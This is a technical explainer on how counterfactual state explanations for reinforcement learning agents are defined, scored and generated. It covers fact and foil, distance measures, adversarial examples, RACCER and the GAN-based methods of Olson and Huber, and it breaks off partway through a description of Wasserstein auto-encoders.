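# Counterfactual explanations of agent actions: how generative models produce them and why people ask for contrastive reasons

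## What a counterfactual state is

A counterfactual explanation of an agent's action is a slightly changed version of what the agent observed, in which the same agent would have acted differently. When the agent sees images, the explanation is an image too. Huber, Demmler and colleagues (2023), in *GANterfactual-RL*, give an example from the Atari game Ms Pac-Man, where a program steers Pac-Man through a maze of pills and ghosts. At one point the program does not take the fastest path to a pill in the top right corner. There is a ghost in the maze, and an onlooker cannot tell whether the program is steering clear of it or has failed to find the fastest path. A second image shows the maze without the ghost, and on that image the program does take the fastest path. (Huber and colleagues conclude that the agent is afraid of the ghost. The two images support something narrower: in this position,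 its choice depended on the ghost being there.)

Programs like this one come out of reinforcement learning, a kind of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. At each step the agent observes a state s and picks an action a. The Pac-Man agent has five actions: do nothing, up, down, left and right. The environment then moves to a new state and pays out a reward r. Training pushes the agent towards a high return, which is the sum of future rewards with later ones counting for less:

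G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1.

Training produces a policy, written π, which maps each state to an action. A deterministic policy gives one action, π(s) = a. A stochastic policy gives a probability for every action, in which case "the action the agent chooses" means the most probable one. In the work on images, the policy is almost always a neural network.

A state in these games is more than one picture. The Pac-Man agent receives the current frame and the previous three so that it can detect movement. The frames are shrunk and converted to greyscale. Huber and colleagues generate a single colour frame, because that is what a person would see, and give the agent four copies of it. Their test therefore shows the agent a scene where nothing moves.

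Now the definition. Take a policy π, a query state s, and a counterfactual action a′ that differs from π(s). A counterfactual state is the s′ that solves

minimise d(s, s′) subject to π(s′) = a′,

where d is some measure of the difference between two states. The policy is the same on both sides; only its input changes. Olson, Khanna and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning*, introduced the concept with a frame from Space Invaders in which the agent moves left and shoots. Take away one enemy and it moves right.

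The result depends heavily on d, which the definition doesn't specify. Huber and colleagues compare pixels, while Olson and colleagues measure distance inside the agent's own network. The answer also need not be unique. Moving the ghost a few corridors away might change the agent's choice just as well as deleting it, and the definition provides no basis for choosing the more instructive change.

Gajcin and Dusparic (2022) raise a deeper objection in *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*. The definition comes from work on classifiers, which make isolated predictions, whereas an agent's action may be part of a plan or serve a goal. They give the example of a self-driving taxi that takes a longer route to pick up a second passenger. The useful explanation is that the taxi would have gone straight to the destination if it had had a different goal. An altered street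 scene can't express this unless the goal is one of the policy's inputs. This objection is weaker for the Atari agents, whose actions depend only on four frames. But even there, what the network learned in training stays the same in every counterfactual state, so the image can show that the ghost affects the action without showing what the agent stands to lose.

### Fact and foil

Both the definition of a counterfactual state and the question it answers involve an alternative action, a′. In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), the computer scientist Tim Miller borrows two terms from the philosopher Peter Lipton. The fact is what happened, and the foil is the alternative the questioner has in mind. Suppose someone asks why Elizabeth opened the door. "Because she was hot" is a good answer if the foil is leaving the door closed, but a bad one if the foil is turning on the air conditioning,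 since being hot would explain that equally well. An answer can also rule out the foil without explaining the fact. In an example from *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), Elmo drinks water, and "because he hates tea" explains why he didn't drink tea but not why he drank anything.

An agent with five actions has four foils in every state. If the foil is going right, the ghost may be the whole answer. If the foil is standing still, deleting the ghost might change nothing, and the answer might lie in a pill further along the corridor. One counterfactual state therefore answers one "rather than". (Some foils are idle: Ms Pac-Man ignores a command to walk into a wall.)

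In conversation, the person asking supplies the foil, but in experiments so far the software has usually chosen it. Huber and colleagues had Pac-Man turn round in corridors and take a random new direction at junctions, while Olson and colleagues picked the action that required the largest change inside the network. Under either rule, the explanation can be correct without addressing what the viewer wanted to know.

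Miller also distinguishes a "foil" from a "counterfactual", a term he reserves for the imagined case in which the cause is missing. In the Pac-Man example, the counterfactual is the maze without the ghost, and the foil is going right. The phrase "counterfactual action", now standard in writing about agents, blurs this distinction because it refers to the foil.

A similar-sounding question is why the agent turned back here when it went straight on in the previous game. Both events happened, so *Contrastive Explanation* (2018) calls the comparison case a surrogate to distinguish it from a foil, which by definition did not occur. A recorded frame from the previous game answers this question, but it does not show what would have had to be different here for the agent to go straight on.

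### Other things called counterfactual

Huber and colleagues say that their images answer "What if?" questions. Amitai, Septon and Amir (2023) say the same of their method in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes*, which changes the action and keeps the state the same. Their agent drives a car on a simulated motorway. The software forces the agent to take its second-best action, lets it follow its own policy for seven steps, and shows the resulting path beside its actual path. The viewer sees a counterfactual outcome, which is where the other action would have led.

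The outcome of an alternative action and a counterfactual state can suggest different things without contradicting each other. If Pac-Man is forced to go right, he may reach the pill unharmed, which suggests that the ghost was harmless. The counterfactual state still shows that the ghost kept the agent away. A person who wants to know whether the agent is too timid needs both, since the outcome is a fact about the game and the counterfactual state is a fact about the policy. Amitai and colleagues concede that their display does not directly answer the "why" question, because viewers have to infer the agent's preferences from what it passed up.

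A third use of the word comes from causal modelling, and here the issue is luck. Kim, Abbasov and colleagues (2026), in *Look Back*, write each step of an environment as

x′ = f(x, a, u),

where x is the current state, a the action, x′ the next state, and u everything random that happened in between. To ask what another action would have done, they first work out from the observed step which u must have occurred (or how probable each candidate is), then swap the action, then run f again with the same u. Suppose the ghost chose its turning at random. A fresh simulation of Pac-Man going right would draw a new turning, so a happy ending might be due to the action or to the draw. With u held fixed, the ghost makes the turning it really made, and any difference comes from the action. Kim and colleagues use this to train agents with less noise in the learning signal, and not to explain them.

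The method of Amitai and colleagues has no such step. It reloads the simulator at the state in question and plays on, which is equivalent only if the environment has no randomness or the reload restores the same randomness. If the policy is deterministic, a counterfactual state also leaves nothing hidden to infer, because anyone can run the network on the altered image and read off the action. The uncertainty is about whether the game could ever have produced that image.

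Counterfactual states are fairly rare in explainable reinforcement learning. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) covers more than 250 papers up to 2024 and counts five that produce them, compared with 32 that produce heat maps of important pixels. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* (2026) reports that researchers have so far applied counterfactuals to reinforcement learning only in simple settings such as grid worlds and Atari games.

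### Scoring a candidate

A generator may hand over an image that fails the definition, so researchers score what comes out. Huber and colleagues use these formulas:

validity = (number of generated states with π(s′) = a′) / (number of generated states)

proximity = 1 − ‖s − s′‖₁ / (255 · n)

sparsity = 1 − ‖s − s′‖₀ / n

Here n is the number of colour values in the image, each between 0 and 255. The first norm adds up the sizes of all the changes, and the second counts how many values changed. Validity describes a batch of images, while the other two measures describe a single pair. Higher values are better for all three measures.

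In a maze shrunk to four grey pixels, n = 4. Read row by row, the query state is (0, 100, 255, 0), with a ghost of brightness 100 at the top right, Pac-Man at 255 at the bottom left, and two black squares. The agent follows a toy rule and goes right if the top right pixel's brightness is below 50, and left otherwise. Here that pixel is 100, so the agent goes left, and the foil is right. Here are some candidate counterfactual states.

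| Candidate s′ | Agent's action | Proximity | Sparsity | Could the game draw it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 255, 0), ghost removed | right | 0.90 | 0.75 | yes |
| (0, 100, 255, 0), nothing changed | left | 1.00 | 1.00 | yes |
| (0, 49, 255, 0), ghost dimmed | right | 0.95 | 0.75 | no |
| (255, 0, 0, 100), another moment of play | right | 0.30 | 0.00 | yes |
| (0, 0, 0, 0), ghost and Pac-Man removed | right | 0.65 | 0.50 | no |

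Four of the five succeed, so validity is 0.8. The unchanged image has perfect proximity and sparsity but explains nothing. The frame from another moment is valid and entirely realistic, but everything in it has changed, so a viewer cannot tell which change mattered. Olson and colleagues had this problem when they searched 25 million recorded steps for the nearest frame with the desired action, because even the nearest frame was not always close.

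Under a strict reading of the definition, the dimmed ghost is a better counterfactual than the removed ghost, even though the game never draws a half-faded ghost. Dimming the ghost changes the original state less than removing it does, and the smallest change that flips a decision always stops just past the point where the decision flips.

Proximity and sparsity can also give very different scores for the same change. If all four pixels shift by a single grey level, proximity is 0.996 but sparsity is zero. Most pixels in a full-sized frame are background, so proximity is close to 1 for almost any method. Huber and colleagues report average proximities between 0.992 and 0.998 across two methods and five agents. Their sparsity averages are much more informative, ranging from 0.32 to 0.97. Validity also differs between methods, and the best value in their comparison is only 0.70.

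The table's last column stands for plausibility, which is how closely a generated state resembles one the environment could produce. It has no agreed formula. Gajcin and Dusparic point out that a classifier's counterfactuals can be compared with its training data, but an agent has no fixed data set, and they conclude that "realistic" still needs a definition. They add that two states may look nearly alike even though no short sequence of moves leads from one to the other. Saulières reproduces a clearly implausible example, a generated frame that is meant to show when the agent would go left but is missing Ms Pac-Man.

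A useless image could probably do well on every criterion. Neural networks are prone to adversarial examples, which are changes to an input that are too small for people to see but still flip the output. Such an image is valid, close to the original and looks exactly like the game, and it is also sparse if only a few pixels change. It does show that the agent's policy is brittle, but a viewer who sees two pictures that look identical learns nothing about ghosts. For this reason, Olson and colleagues warn that a high probability of a′ is a misleading measure of quality, and they turned to human judges.

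### The networks behind the images

Searching pixel by pixel tends to produce dimmed objects or changes too small to see, so most methods for images work on a compressed description of the frame and turn that back into a picture. The network that compresses the frame is called an encoder. The Space Invaders agent of Olson and colleagues already contains one. Its early layers reduce four frames of 80 by 80 pixels, or 25,600 numbers, to 256 numbers, from which a last layer computes the action probabilities. Olson and colleagues also train a separate encoder that reduces a frame to 16 numbers.

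The latent space is the space of all such lists of numbers. The encoder maps each frame to a point in it, and a small step from that point can change the picture coherently, for example by removing an enemy, whereas a small change to the pixels would only add speckle. Training maps real frames to some regions and leaves others empty, and a point in an empty region decodes to a meaningless picture. The usual remedy is to add a term to the training objective that penalises the encoder when the overall distribution of its points differs from a simple one chosen in advance, which leaves fewer gaps.

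A generator G maps a latent point back to an image. The simplest way to get one is to train it together with an encoder E as an auto-encoder, minimising the reconstruction error ‖G(E(s)) − s‖² over many recorded frames s. This objective does not involve actions. If the generator also takes the desired action as an input, it can in principle produce a different frame for each foil from the same latent point. But when the latent point already contains everything needed to rebuild the frame, training does not push the generator to use the action.

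Adversarial training, which here means training two networks against each other and does not refer to adversarial examples, helps with both the realism and the neglected input. In a generative adversarial network (GAN), a discriminator learns to tell real images from generated ones while the generator learns to make images that the discriminator misclassifies, so nobody has to specify what a realistic frame looks like. The same method can remove information from a latent point. Olson and colleagues take this idea from Fader Networks, a system that encodes a picture of a flower in a latent point that keeps its shape and background but not its colour. The discriminator receives only the latent point and learns to predict the colour, while the encoder learns to make that prediction fail. The generator then has to take the colour from its extra input, so a user who supplies a new colour gets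 the same flower in that colour. For a counterfactual state, the extra input is the agent's action instead of a colour.

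## Searching for the smallest change that flips the action

The usual way to search for a counterfactual comes from work on decisions about people. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, wanted a bank to be able to tell a rejected applicant what income would have earned the loan, without having to describe the inside of its model. Their method leaves the trained model f as it is and looks for a new input s′ that solves

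min over s′, max over λ: λ · (f(s′) − t)² + d(s, s′).

Here s is the original input and t is the output the questioner wanted. The first term is the squared gap between t and the model's output for s′, and the second is the distance between s′ and s. The number λ sets how much the first term counts relative to the second. Maximising over λ makes the penalty for any remaining gap arbitrarily large, so s′ has to close it. In practice, Wachter and colleagues solve for s′ with one value of λ, then raise λ and solve again until the output is close enough to the target. For an agent, f can be the probability the policy assigns to the counterfactual action, or a score that decides between two actions.

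A simplified Pac-Man agent observes only x, its distance to the nearest ghost, and y, the seconds of immunity it has left. It advances when 2x + y exceeds 5 and holds back otherwise. At (1, 4) the sum is 6, so it advances. To find out why it didn't hold back, we can run the search with f as the sum 2x + y, t as 5, and d as the squared straight-line distance from (1, 4). With λ = 1, the search settles at (0.67, 3.83). The sum there is 5.17 and the agent still advances, because moving any closer to 5 would add more to d than it would take off the λ-weighted penalty for missing t. With λ = 10, the search reaches (0.61, 3.80), where the sum is 5.02. As λ grows, the answer approaches (0.6, 3.8), the point on the line 2x + y = 5 nearest to (1, 4).

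A neural network's decision boundary is curved, so the search can get stuck at a local optimum. Wachter and colleagues run the search from several random starting points and keep the best result. They also suggest showing people some of the other results.

### The distance measure partly decides the explanation

The answer (0.6, 3.8) means "if the ghost had been 0.4 closer and the immunity 0.2 seconds shorter", which is not how people talk. Straight-line distance squares each change, so it favors two small changes over one larger one and tends to alter every feature a little. If you add up the absolute changes instead (the L1 norm, or Manhattan distance), the smallest total comes from changing only one feature. Lowering x to 0.5 is a change of 0.5, while lowering y to 3 is a change of 1, so the explanation is about the ghost.

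If we measure y in tens of seconds instead, the agent and the game stay the same, but the rule becomes 2x + 10y > 5 and the agent is at (1, 0.4). Lowering y by only 0.1, to 0.3, is enough to stop it, so the explanation is now about the immunity.

| Distance measure | Nearest state where the agent holds back, with y in seconds | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| Straight-line, y in seconds | (0.6, 3.8) | ghost closer, immunity slightly shorter |
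| Straight-line, y in tens of seconds | (0.98, 3.04) | immunity shorter |
| Sum of absolute changes, y in seconds | (0.5, 4) | ghost closer |
| Sum of absolute changes, y in tens of seconds | (1, 3) | immunity shorter |

Wachter and colleagues remove the effect of units by dividing the change in each feature by that feature's median absolute deviation, the typical amount by which it strays from its median in the data. Suppose recorded games give a deviation of 1 for the distance and 4 seconds for the immunity. Lowering x by 0.5 then counts as 0.5 and lowering y by one second counts as 0.25, whatever unit y is in, so the explanation is about immunity. But if immunity strays by only one second in the recordings, lowering y by one second counts as 1, and the explanation is about the ghost again. The explanation therefore no longer depends on the units, but it still depends on the recordings,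 which for an agent depend on where its own policy tends to take it.

Outside toy examples, too, the choice of distance measure can change the answer for the same student and network. Wachter and colleagues trained a small network to predict law students' first-year marks from their earlier grade average, entrance exam score and race. It predicted above-average marks for one student with a grade average of 3.7 and an exam score of 48. They then searched for the smallest change that would make the prediction average. With plain squared distance, the answer was a grade average of −1.6 and an exam score of 45.9. Grade averages vary over a much narrower range than exam scores, so the search counted a huge drop in grades as a small change. When they scaled each feature by its spread, the answer was 3.5 and 33.1. When they used absolute changes divided by the median deviation, the grade average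 stayed at 3.7 and the exam score fell to 32.4.

There is no agreed measure to fall back on. Saleem, Raza and Williams (2026), in *Class-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Counterfactual Explanation Generation*, list several that researchers use for classifiers, and choose cosine distance for their own method because it stays between 0 and 1. Cosine distance compares only the direction of two lists of numbers. In the Pac-Man example, shrinking both features by a sixth gives (0.83, 3.33), which stops the agent at a cosine distance of zero. (Saleem and colleagues also penalise the number of features changed, which would count against this answer.)

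A single counterfactual also leaves out some of the features that a decision depends on. The state (0.5, 4) leaves out immunity, although the agent's choice depends on it too, and a method that scores features would give some weight to both immunity and what the counterfactual changed. Wachter and colleagues make the same point about discrimination. A counterfactual that has to change someone's race shows that the decision depended on race, but one that leaves race unchanged doesn't show that race was irrelevant.

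### Why a search over pixels finds adversarial examples

Now replace the two numbers with a screen. The Space Invaders agent of Olson and colleagues takes in 25,600 pixel values between 0 (black) and 1 (white). Suppose, to keep the arithmetic easy, that its action also depends on a weighted sum, that every weight is either 0.01 or −0.01, and that the sum is again 1 above the threshold. Shift each pixel by 1/256 in whichever direction lowers the sum. The sum falls by 25,600 × 0.01 × 1/256 = 1, and the action flips. A shift of 1/256 is about one grey level, which nobody will notice. (Black pixels can't get darker, so some of the others might have to move by two or three levels.)

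Erasing a white ghost that covers 100 of these values could lower the sum by 1 as well, if all its weights have the same sign. But the straight-line length of that change is 10, and the length of the invisible one is 0.625. A search for the smallest change will pick the invisible one every time. The result is an adversarial example. (The term also covers changes that people can see but can't make sense of.)

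Real networks are more complex than a weighted sum, and researchers still disagree about why adversarial examples exist. *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples* (Freiesleben, 2020) reviews several theories. One is that adversarial examples arise because many networks behave almost linearly, like the sum above. Another is that networks learn patterns in the training data that do predict the right answer but are fragile and that people don't use. If the second theory is right, the speckle accurately shows what the network responds to but is still useless to a viewer.

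Freiesleben argues that the search goes wrong because training images fill a tiny part of the space of possible images, and those from different classes lie far apart. The nearest input with a different output is therefore likely to resemble nothing in training, and the network's output is unreliable on such inputs. This explanation fits agents a little less well than classifiers, because two consecutive frames of a game can look much alike yet require different actions. But even consecutive frames differ by a moved ghost or bullet, and faint speckle can be a smaller change than that.

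Wachter and colleagues described an adversarial example as "a counterfactual by a different name", but they thought two things set it apart. Most work on adversarial examples used distance measures that spread the change over many pixels, and the altered images seemed to lie just outside the space of real ones. Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, reject both distinctions. They answer the first with an experiment in which changing one pixel was enough to make a network misclassify most images. That change is sparse and visible to a person, but it explains nothing. They answer the second by pointing out that adversarial images still fool networks after being printed and photographed with a poor camera, so the images can't be impossible. Browne and Swift conclude that counterfactuals and adversarial examples are formally the same, but differ in whether their features mean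 something to the person reading the explanation, as income does and the redness of one pixel doesn't.

Freiesleben disagrees, arguing that only adversarial examples have to be misclassified. A classifier that labels every handwritten digit correctly still has counterfactuals, such as a 3 redrawn until it is a 9, but it has no adversarial examples. He also doesn't think the two can be separated by whether the changed features are meaningful. A loan applicant who gets approved by falsely claiming two extra pets has fooled the bank with a feature that everyone understands.

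Freiesleben is right that counterfactual explanations and adversarial examples differ, but his criterion is hard to apply to agents. A digit has a correct label, whereas a position in a game may have several equally good moves. A perfect player with no reason to prefer left to right could switch between them because of a change of one grey level, without making a mistake. The changed image isn't adversarial by Freiesleben's test, yet it doesn't help the viewer understand the choice. Browne and Swift's test is more useful here. It also works for the pets example, since "two more pets would have got you the loan" is a good explanation of a bad model.

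Freiesleben adds a lesser difference: an attacker can tolerate a bigger change than necessary. In an explanation, the excess is misleading. The state (0.5, 2) also makes the Pac-Man agent hold back, but anyone who saw it would think that losing immunity was necessary, when moving the ghost was enough.

Olson and colleagues tried the Contrastive Explanation Method on Atari frames, treating each pixel as a feature. This technique for classifiers looks for "pertinent negatives", meaning things absent from the input whose presence would change the output. Even after an extensive search for good settings, the altered frames either looked identical to the originals or were covered in "snow", like television static. Olson and colleagues judged them too poor to use even as a baseline in their experiments with people. A frame that looks unchanged could be a failed search or an adversarial example,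 and you can't tell which by looking. These are the failures one would expect from a search over pixels, with changes too small to see or too scattered to mean anything. But this was only one method, and it proved hard to tune, so the result doesn't rule out every search over pixels.

### Retrieving a recorded state

One way to avoid unrealistic images is to retrieve a real frame instead of generating one, as Olson and colleagues did with 25 million recorded steps. The agent made some random moves for variety, and for each step they stored the frame, the action, and 256 numbers from inside the agent's network. To explain a new state, they computed its 256 numbers, searched the records with the counterfactual action, and displayed the frame whose numbers were closest in straight-line distance.

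Every frame that this method returns came from the game, but even 25 million frames are not enough to ensure a good match. A good match has to be nearly identical to the query state and differ only where it matters. As a rough estimate, if the ship can stand in 100 places, the block of enemies in 50, and a single enemy bullet at any of 8,000 points, there are 40 million possible positions, before counting which enemies are still alive. The records are also unevenly spread, since an agent with a settled policy gets into the same sort of position again and again. An agent that reliably keeps away from ghosts, for example, will leave few records of what it does beside one.

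The choice of distance matters here too, because two frames can be close in the agent's 256 numbers but look quite different on the screen when their differences hardly affect those numbers. A viewer comparing them will see several differences and may focus on one that played no part in the decision. In a later experiment, people were worse at spotting a faulty agent with retrieved frames than with generated ones.

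Saleem and colleagues make a related complaint that retrieval for classifiers searches only near recorded cases and may miss a better explanation elsewhere. Some methods therefore start from the retrieved case and look for a version with fewer differences. One method for photographs pastes regions of a second image into the first until the class changes. Olson and colleagues note that the results can look odd when the objects in the two images have different poses.

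### States the agent could reach

A retrieved frame shows that a state can occur somewhere in the game, but not that it could have followed from this one. The Pac-Man agent can't get from (1, 4) to (0.5, 4) at all, unless it finds more immunity on the way, because the ghost can't come closer without time passing. This is one reason why Gajcin and Dusparic think that the definition needs changing for agents. They went on to develop RACCER, which searches through the actions that lead from one state to another and not through altered inputs. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* describes its three criteria:

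- Reachability is the number of actions between the original state and the counterfactual state, and fewer is better.
- Fidelity is high when the path consists of actions that the policy being explained would probably take.
- Stochastic uncertainty is low when the path leads to the counterfactual state reliably, even though the environment is partly random.

These can conflict. Suppose each action takes one second and advancing reduces the distance by 0.2, after which the ghost either stays put or backs away by 0.3, with equal chance. The agent advances from (1, 4). If the ghost stays put, the new state is (0.8, 3), the sum is 4.6, and the agent holds back. If the ghost backs away, the state is (1.1, 3), the sum is 5.2, and the agent keeps advancing. A counterfactual state is therefore one step away, along a path the policy itself would take, but the agent has only an even chance of reaching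 it. After two advances, the immunity is down to 2 seconds and the agent holds back wherever the ghost went. That outcome is certain, but it takes an extra step, and in half the cases the policy would not have made the second advance. Both counterfactuals shift the explanation towards the immunity running out, which the smallest single change, (0.5, 4), left out.

RACCER has three versions. The original builds a tree of possible action sequences and explores the promising branches. RACCER-Advance also searches forward, but it uses an evolutionary algorithm, which varies and recombines a population of action sequences and keeps those that do best on the three criteria. RACCER-Rewind goes back several steps and searches for different actions that would have led to a state where the agent now acts differently. For example, if the Pac-Man agent had waited for a second after gaining its immunity,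 and the ghost were where it is now, the state would be (1, 3) and the agent would hold back. Editing the current screen would not show how that earlier delay changes the agent's action.

*Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* compares all three with GANterfactual-RL, Huber and colleagues' method, which trains a generator to produce the changed state directly. The comparison uses a simulation of New York's bike-sharing scheme with five stations. The agent observes 38 features, such as the weather and the number of bikes at each station, and decides how many bikes to move, from which station, and to which. Out of 306 states, the researchers used the 100 in which the gap between the best and worst actions was large.

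| Method | Training beforehand | Time per explanation | Features changed | Plausible states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GANterfactual-RL | about 50,000 s | under 0.001 s | 69% | 82% |
| RACCER, tree search | none | 191 s | 31% | 100% |
| RACCER-Advance | none | 35 s | 57% | 100% |
| RACCER-Rewind | none | 71 s | 59% | 100% |

All four methods found a counterfactual for 99% of the states, with almost the same proximity scores, between 0.56 and 0.57. According to the study's text, the tree search scored slightly better on proximity, but it ranks last in the study's figures. The clearest trade-off is between training time and response time. The generator needs more than half a day of training and then answers at once, while the searches need no training but take half a minute to three minutes to answer.

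The researchers counted a state as plausible if it broke none of three rules, one of which is that a station can't hold more bikes than its capacity. The three searches only visit states that the simulator produces, so they could hardly have scored below 100%. GANterfactual-RL was built for images and had to be adapted to a list of 38 numbers, so its 82% is weak evidence of how it performs on game frames. The task was also easier than the Atari one, because any other action counted as a success. An action specified one of five sources, one of five destinations and up to ten bikes, so moving four bikes instead of five was enough. The researchers, from the group behind RACCER, didn't test whether any of these explanations helped people.

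The searches must also be able to return the environment to a chosen state and try something else from there. The researchers had to add that function to the bike simulator themselves, and it would be impossible with a real bike scheme. A generator doesn't have this requirement because it needs only recordings.

Other researchers keep the starting state and look for the smallest change to a whole sequence of actions. Dong, Zhang and Feng (2025), in *Counterfactual Explanations for Continuous Action Reinforcement Learning*, apply this to an agent that doses insulin for a simulated diabetes patient. They look for a sequence of doses that earns a higher total reward than the recorded one and differs from it as little as possible, where the difference is

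D = Σ |aᵢ − a′ᵢ| / (|aᵢ| + δ).

Here aᵢ is the recorded dose at step i, a′ᵢ is the alternative, and δ is a small number that prevents division by zero. In one example, the recorded hour earned a reward of 12.8, and an alternative at a distance of 1.13 earned 13.7. To find such sequences, the method trains a new policy to maximise the reward minus λ times D, which is another form of the trade-off between output and distance. The distance measure affects the answer here too. Doubling a dose of 0.03 units counts as a distance of about 1, while adding the same 0.03 to a dose of one unit counts as about 0.03, so the method tends to adjust large doses rather than small ones. The result shows how the hour could have gone better, but not why the agent chose the doses it did. Since the method doesn't hold luck fixed, part of an improvement may also be due to chance.

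As Dong and colleagues summarise it, Gajcin and Dusparic's redefinition also lets a counterfactual change the agent's goals. In the Pac-Man example, the number 5 could stand for the agent's caution. If it were 6, the agent would hold back at (1, 4) with the ghost and the immunity unchanged. Even if the caution level were an input to the policy, or someone trained a second agent with different rewards, a search would need a distance measure to compare one more unit of caution with a ghost half a unit closer, and neither the game nor the policy supplies one.

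## Generating the changed image from the agent's latent space

Searching over pixels tends to produce speckle, and even 25 million recorded frames may not contain a close match. Olson and colleagues therefore search the numbers inside the agent's own network and train a generator to draw the result. Gajcin and Dusparic call this the first method for generating counterfactuals for reinforcement learning agents. *Counterfactual States for Atari Agents via Generative Deep Learning* (Olson, Neal and colleagues, 2019) set out the design. The 2021 paper kept it but changed some settings and added a correction for small objects.

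The method requires access to the agent's internals. The agent's early layers, A, compute the 256 numbers z = A(s), and its last layer, π, turns z into action probabilities. You need to read z, feed altered versions of it into π, and calculate how the action probabilities change. Huber and colleagues count this requirement as a drawback, and it rules out any agent that you can only watch playing.

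You also need a long record of play. In the 2019 version, the agent played for 40 million steps, with a 20% chance of a random move at each one. The record pairs each state with the probabilities of all the actions, which gives more information than the chosen action alone. Once you have the record, you no longer need the game. Olson and colleagues leave the agent's weights unchanged and train five new networks around it.

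| Network | Input | Output | Training objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder E | game image s | 16 numbers, E(s) | let G rebuild s, but keep D from predicting the action probabilities |
| Generator G | E(s) and action probabilities | game image | match s |
| Discriminator D | E(s) | action probabilities | match the agent's |
| Wasserstein encoder E_W | z | 128 numbers, z_w | keep the information in z, in a space without large gaps |
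| Wasserstein decoder D_W | z_w | 256 numbers | match z |

The first three networks learn to generate a frame from a given list of action probabilities. The last two help decide which probabilities to use.

### Taking the action out of the picture

E and G form an auto-encoder with one extra input. Their reconstruction loss is

L_AE = average over recorded states of ‖G(E(s), π(z)) − s‖².

G receives the action probabilities at every layer, but this loss alone doesn't make it use them. *Fader Networks* (Lample, Zeghidour and colleagues, 2017) describes the same problem with photographs of faces, where changing a label such as "glasses" had no effect.

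Olson and colleagues adapt Lample and colleagues' adversarial training, with a discriminator D that predicts action probabilities instead of labels. It minimises

L_D = average of ‖D(E(s)) − π(z)‖².

E learns at the same time to make D's predictions uninformative. The measure for this is entropy, H(p) = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, which is highest when every action has the same probability. For a Space Invaders agent with six actions, a prediction of 95% for one action and 1% for each of the others has an entropy of 0.28. A prediction of one sixth for each has an entropy of 1.79. The encoder's extra loss is

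L_Adv = −λ · average of H(D(E(s))),

where λ sets how much this loss counts next to the reconstruction loss.

Lample and colleagues used a simpler target, training the encoder to push the discriminator towards the opposite label, such as "no glasses" for a face with glasses. This does not carry over directly to actions, because an action has no single opposite. A reliably wrong discriminator would also show that the encoding still contained the information, since anyone could reverse its answers. Entropy avoids both problems but is also an imperfect target. Suppose the agent shoots half the time. If E(s) contained no information about the action, the best prediction would be the agent's average behaviour, with 50% for shooting. The discriminator would therefore not give the equal probabilities that maximise entropy, and part of the loss would remain even after E had removed everything it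 should.

If the training works, E(s) contains only information unrelated to the action probabilities, and G has to get the rest from its extra input. Huber and colleagues think this explains why the method can expose a flawed Space Invaders agent that cannot see its own ship. The ship doesn't influence that agent's choices, so training does little to make E remove it. In the counterfactual state, the ship stays where it was while other objects change.

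In 2019, Olson and colleagues tested a version of the method without the encoder, the discriminator and both Wasserstein networks. They trained a generator to draw the frame from the agent's latent representation, z, alone. To get a counterfactual state, they changed z step by step until the agent favoured the other action, then generated a frame from the changed z. People rated the realism of these frames at 1.93 on a scale from 1 to 6, compared with 4.00 for the full method and 4.97 for frames from the game.

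This comparison shows that z alone is a poor basis for generating an image. One likely reason is that the agent's training shaped z for choosing actions, so z can lack anything on the screen that doesn't help with that. But Olson and colleagues removed several parts at once, so we can't tell from the low rating which of the removals caused it.

### How much to remove

If λ is too low, E(s) keeps most of the information about the action. G can then reconstruct the frame without using the probabilities, so changing them has little visible effect. If λ is too high, E(s) loses details necessary for reconstructing the frame, and six probabilities cannot replace them. For example, the agent may be equally likely to shoot in thousands of different positions. Given only that probability, a generator trained on squared error minimizes its error by drawing roughly the average of those positions, a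 frame that would never appear in the game. Lample and colleagues found the same trade-off with faces, where a high weight blurred the photographs and a low one weakened the edits. They also had to start the weight at zero and raise it gradually over the first 500,000 training steps.

There is no formula for choosing a good λ. Olson and colleagues settled on 20 in 2019. In 2021 they used 50 for the normal Space Invaders agent and 100 for the flawed one. The different values make the two agents' counterfactual states a little harder to compare, because λ affects how much of the picture changes, so some of the difference could come from λ rather than from the agents.

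The reconstruction loss also gives little weight to small objects. Suppose a frame has 6,400 pixels with brightness between 0 and 1, and a white bullet covers four of them. If G leaves the bullet out, the squared error goes up by 4. It goes up by the same amount if G gets every pixel wrong by 0.025, which is too little to notice. Training therefore rewards G as much for correcting that unnoticeable error as for drawing the bullet. In the 2019 version, shots did disappear from the generated frames. Olson and colleagues pointed out that such objects could matter more in other games, such as Pong, where the small object is the ball.

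The 2021 version clips the loss to keep bullets in the generated image, so errors below a threshold stop counting. With a threshold above 0.025, the haze no longer counts but the missing bullet counts as much as before, so training concentrates on the bullet. Clipping doesn't fully solve the problem, and the 2021 paper still discusses vanishing bullets.

### Making the latent space safe to move in

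Olson and colleagues prefer to start from the agent's own z and look for a nearby point where the agent would favour the other action. They argue against the more obvious method, which is to keep E(s), set the probability of the counterfactual action to 100%, and have G draw the frame. The agent may never produce such probabilities in play, so G would have to draw from an input unlike any in its training, and the frame could look unrealistic.

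Real game states leave parts of the agent's latent space empty. *Wasserstein Auto-Encoders* (Tolstikhin, Bousquet and colleagues, 2017) describes similar "holes" in ordinary auto-encoders. A search that moves in a straight line from a real state can easily end in a hole, where the last layer's output is little evidence of how the agent plays.

The two Wasserstein networks re-describe z in a space with fewer holes. E_W compresses the 256 numbers to 128 and D_W expands them again. Their loss is

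L_WAE = average of ‖D_W(E_W(z)) − z‖² + MMD.

The second term is the maximum mean discrepancy, a measure of how far apart two clouds of points are. In the method of Tolstikhin and colleagues, one cloud is the encoded data and the other consists of random draws from a simple distribution, such as a bell curve in every dimension. With a function k that is large for two points close together and small for two points far apart, the squared discrepancy is roughly

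average k within the data + average k within the draws − 2 · average k between data and draws.

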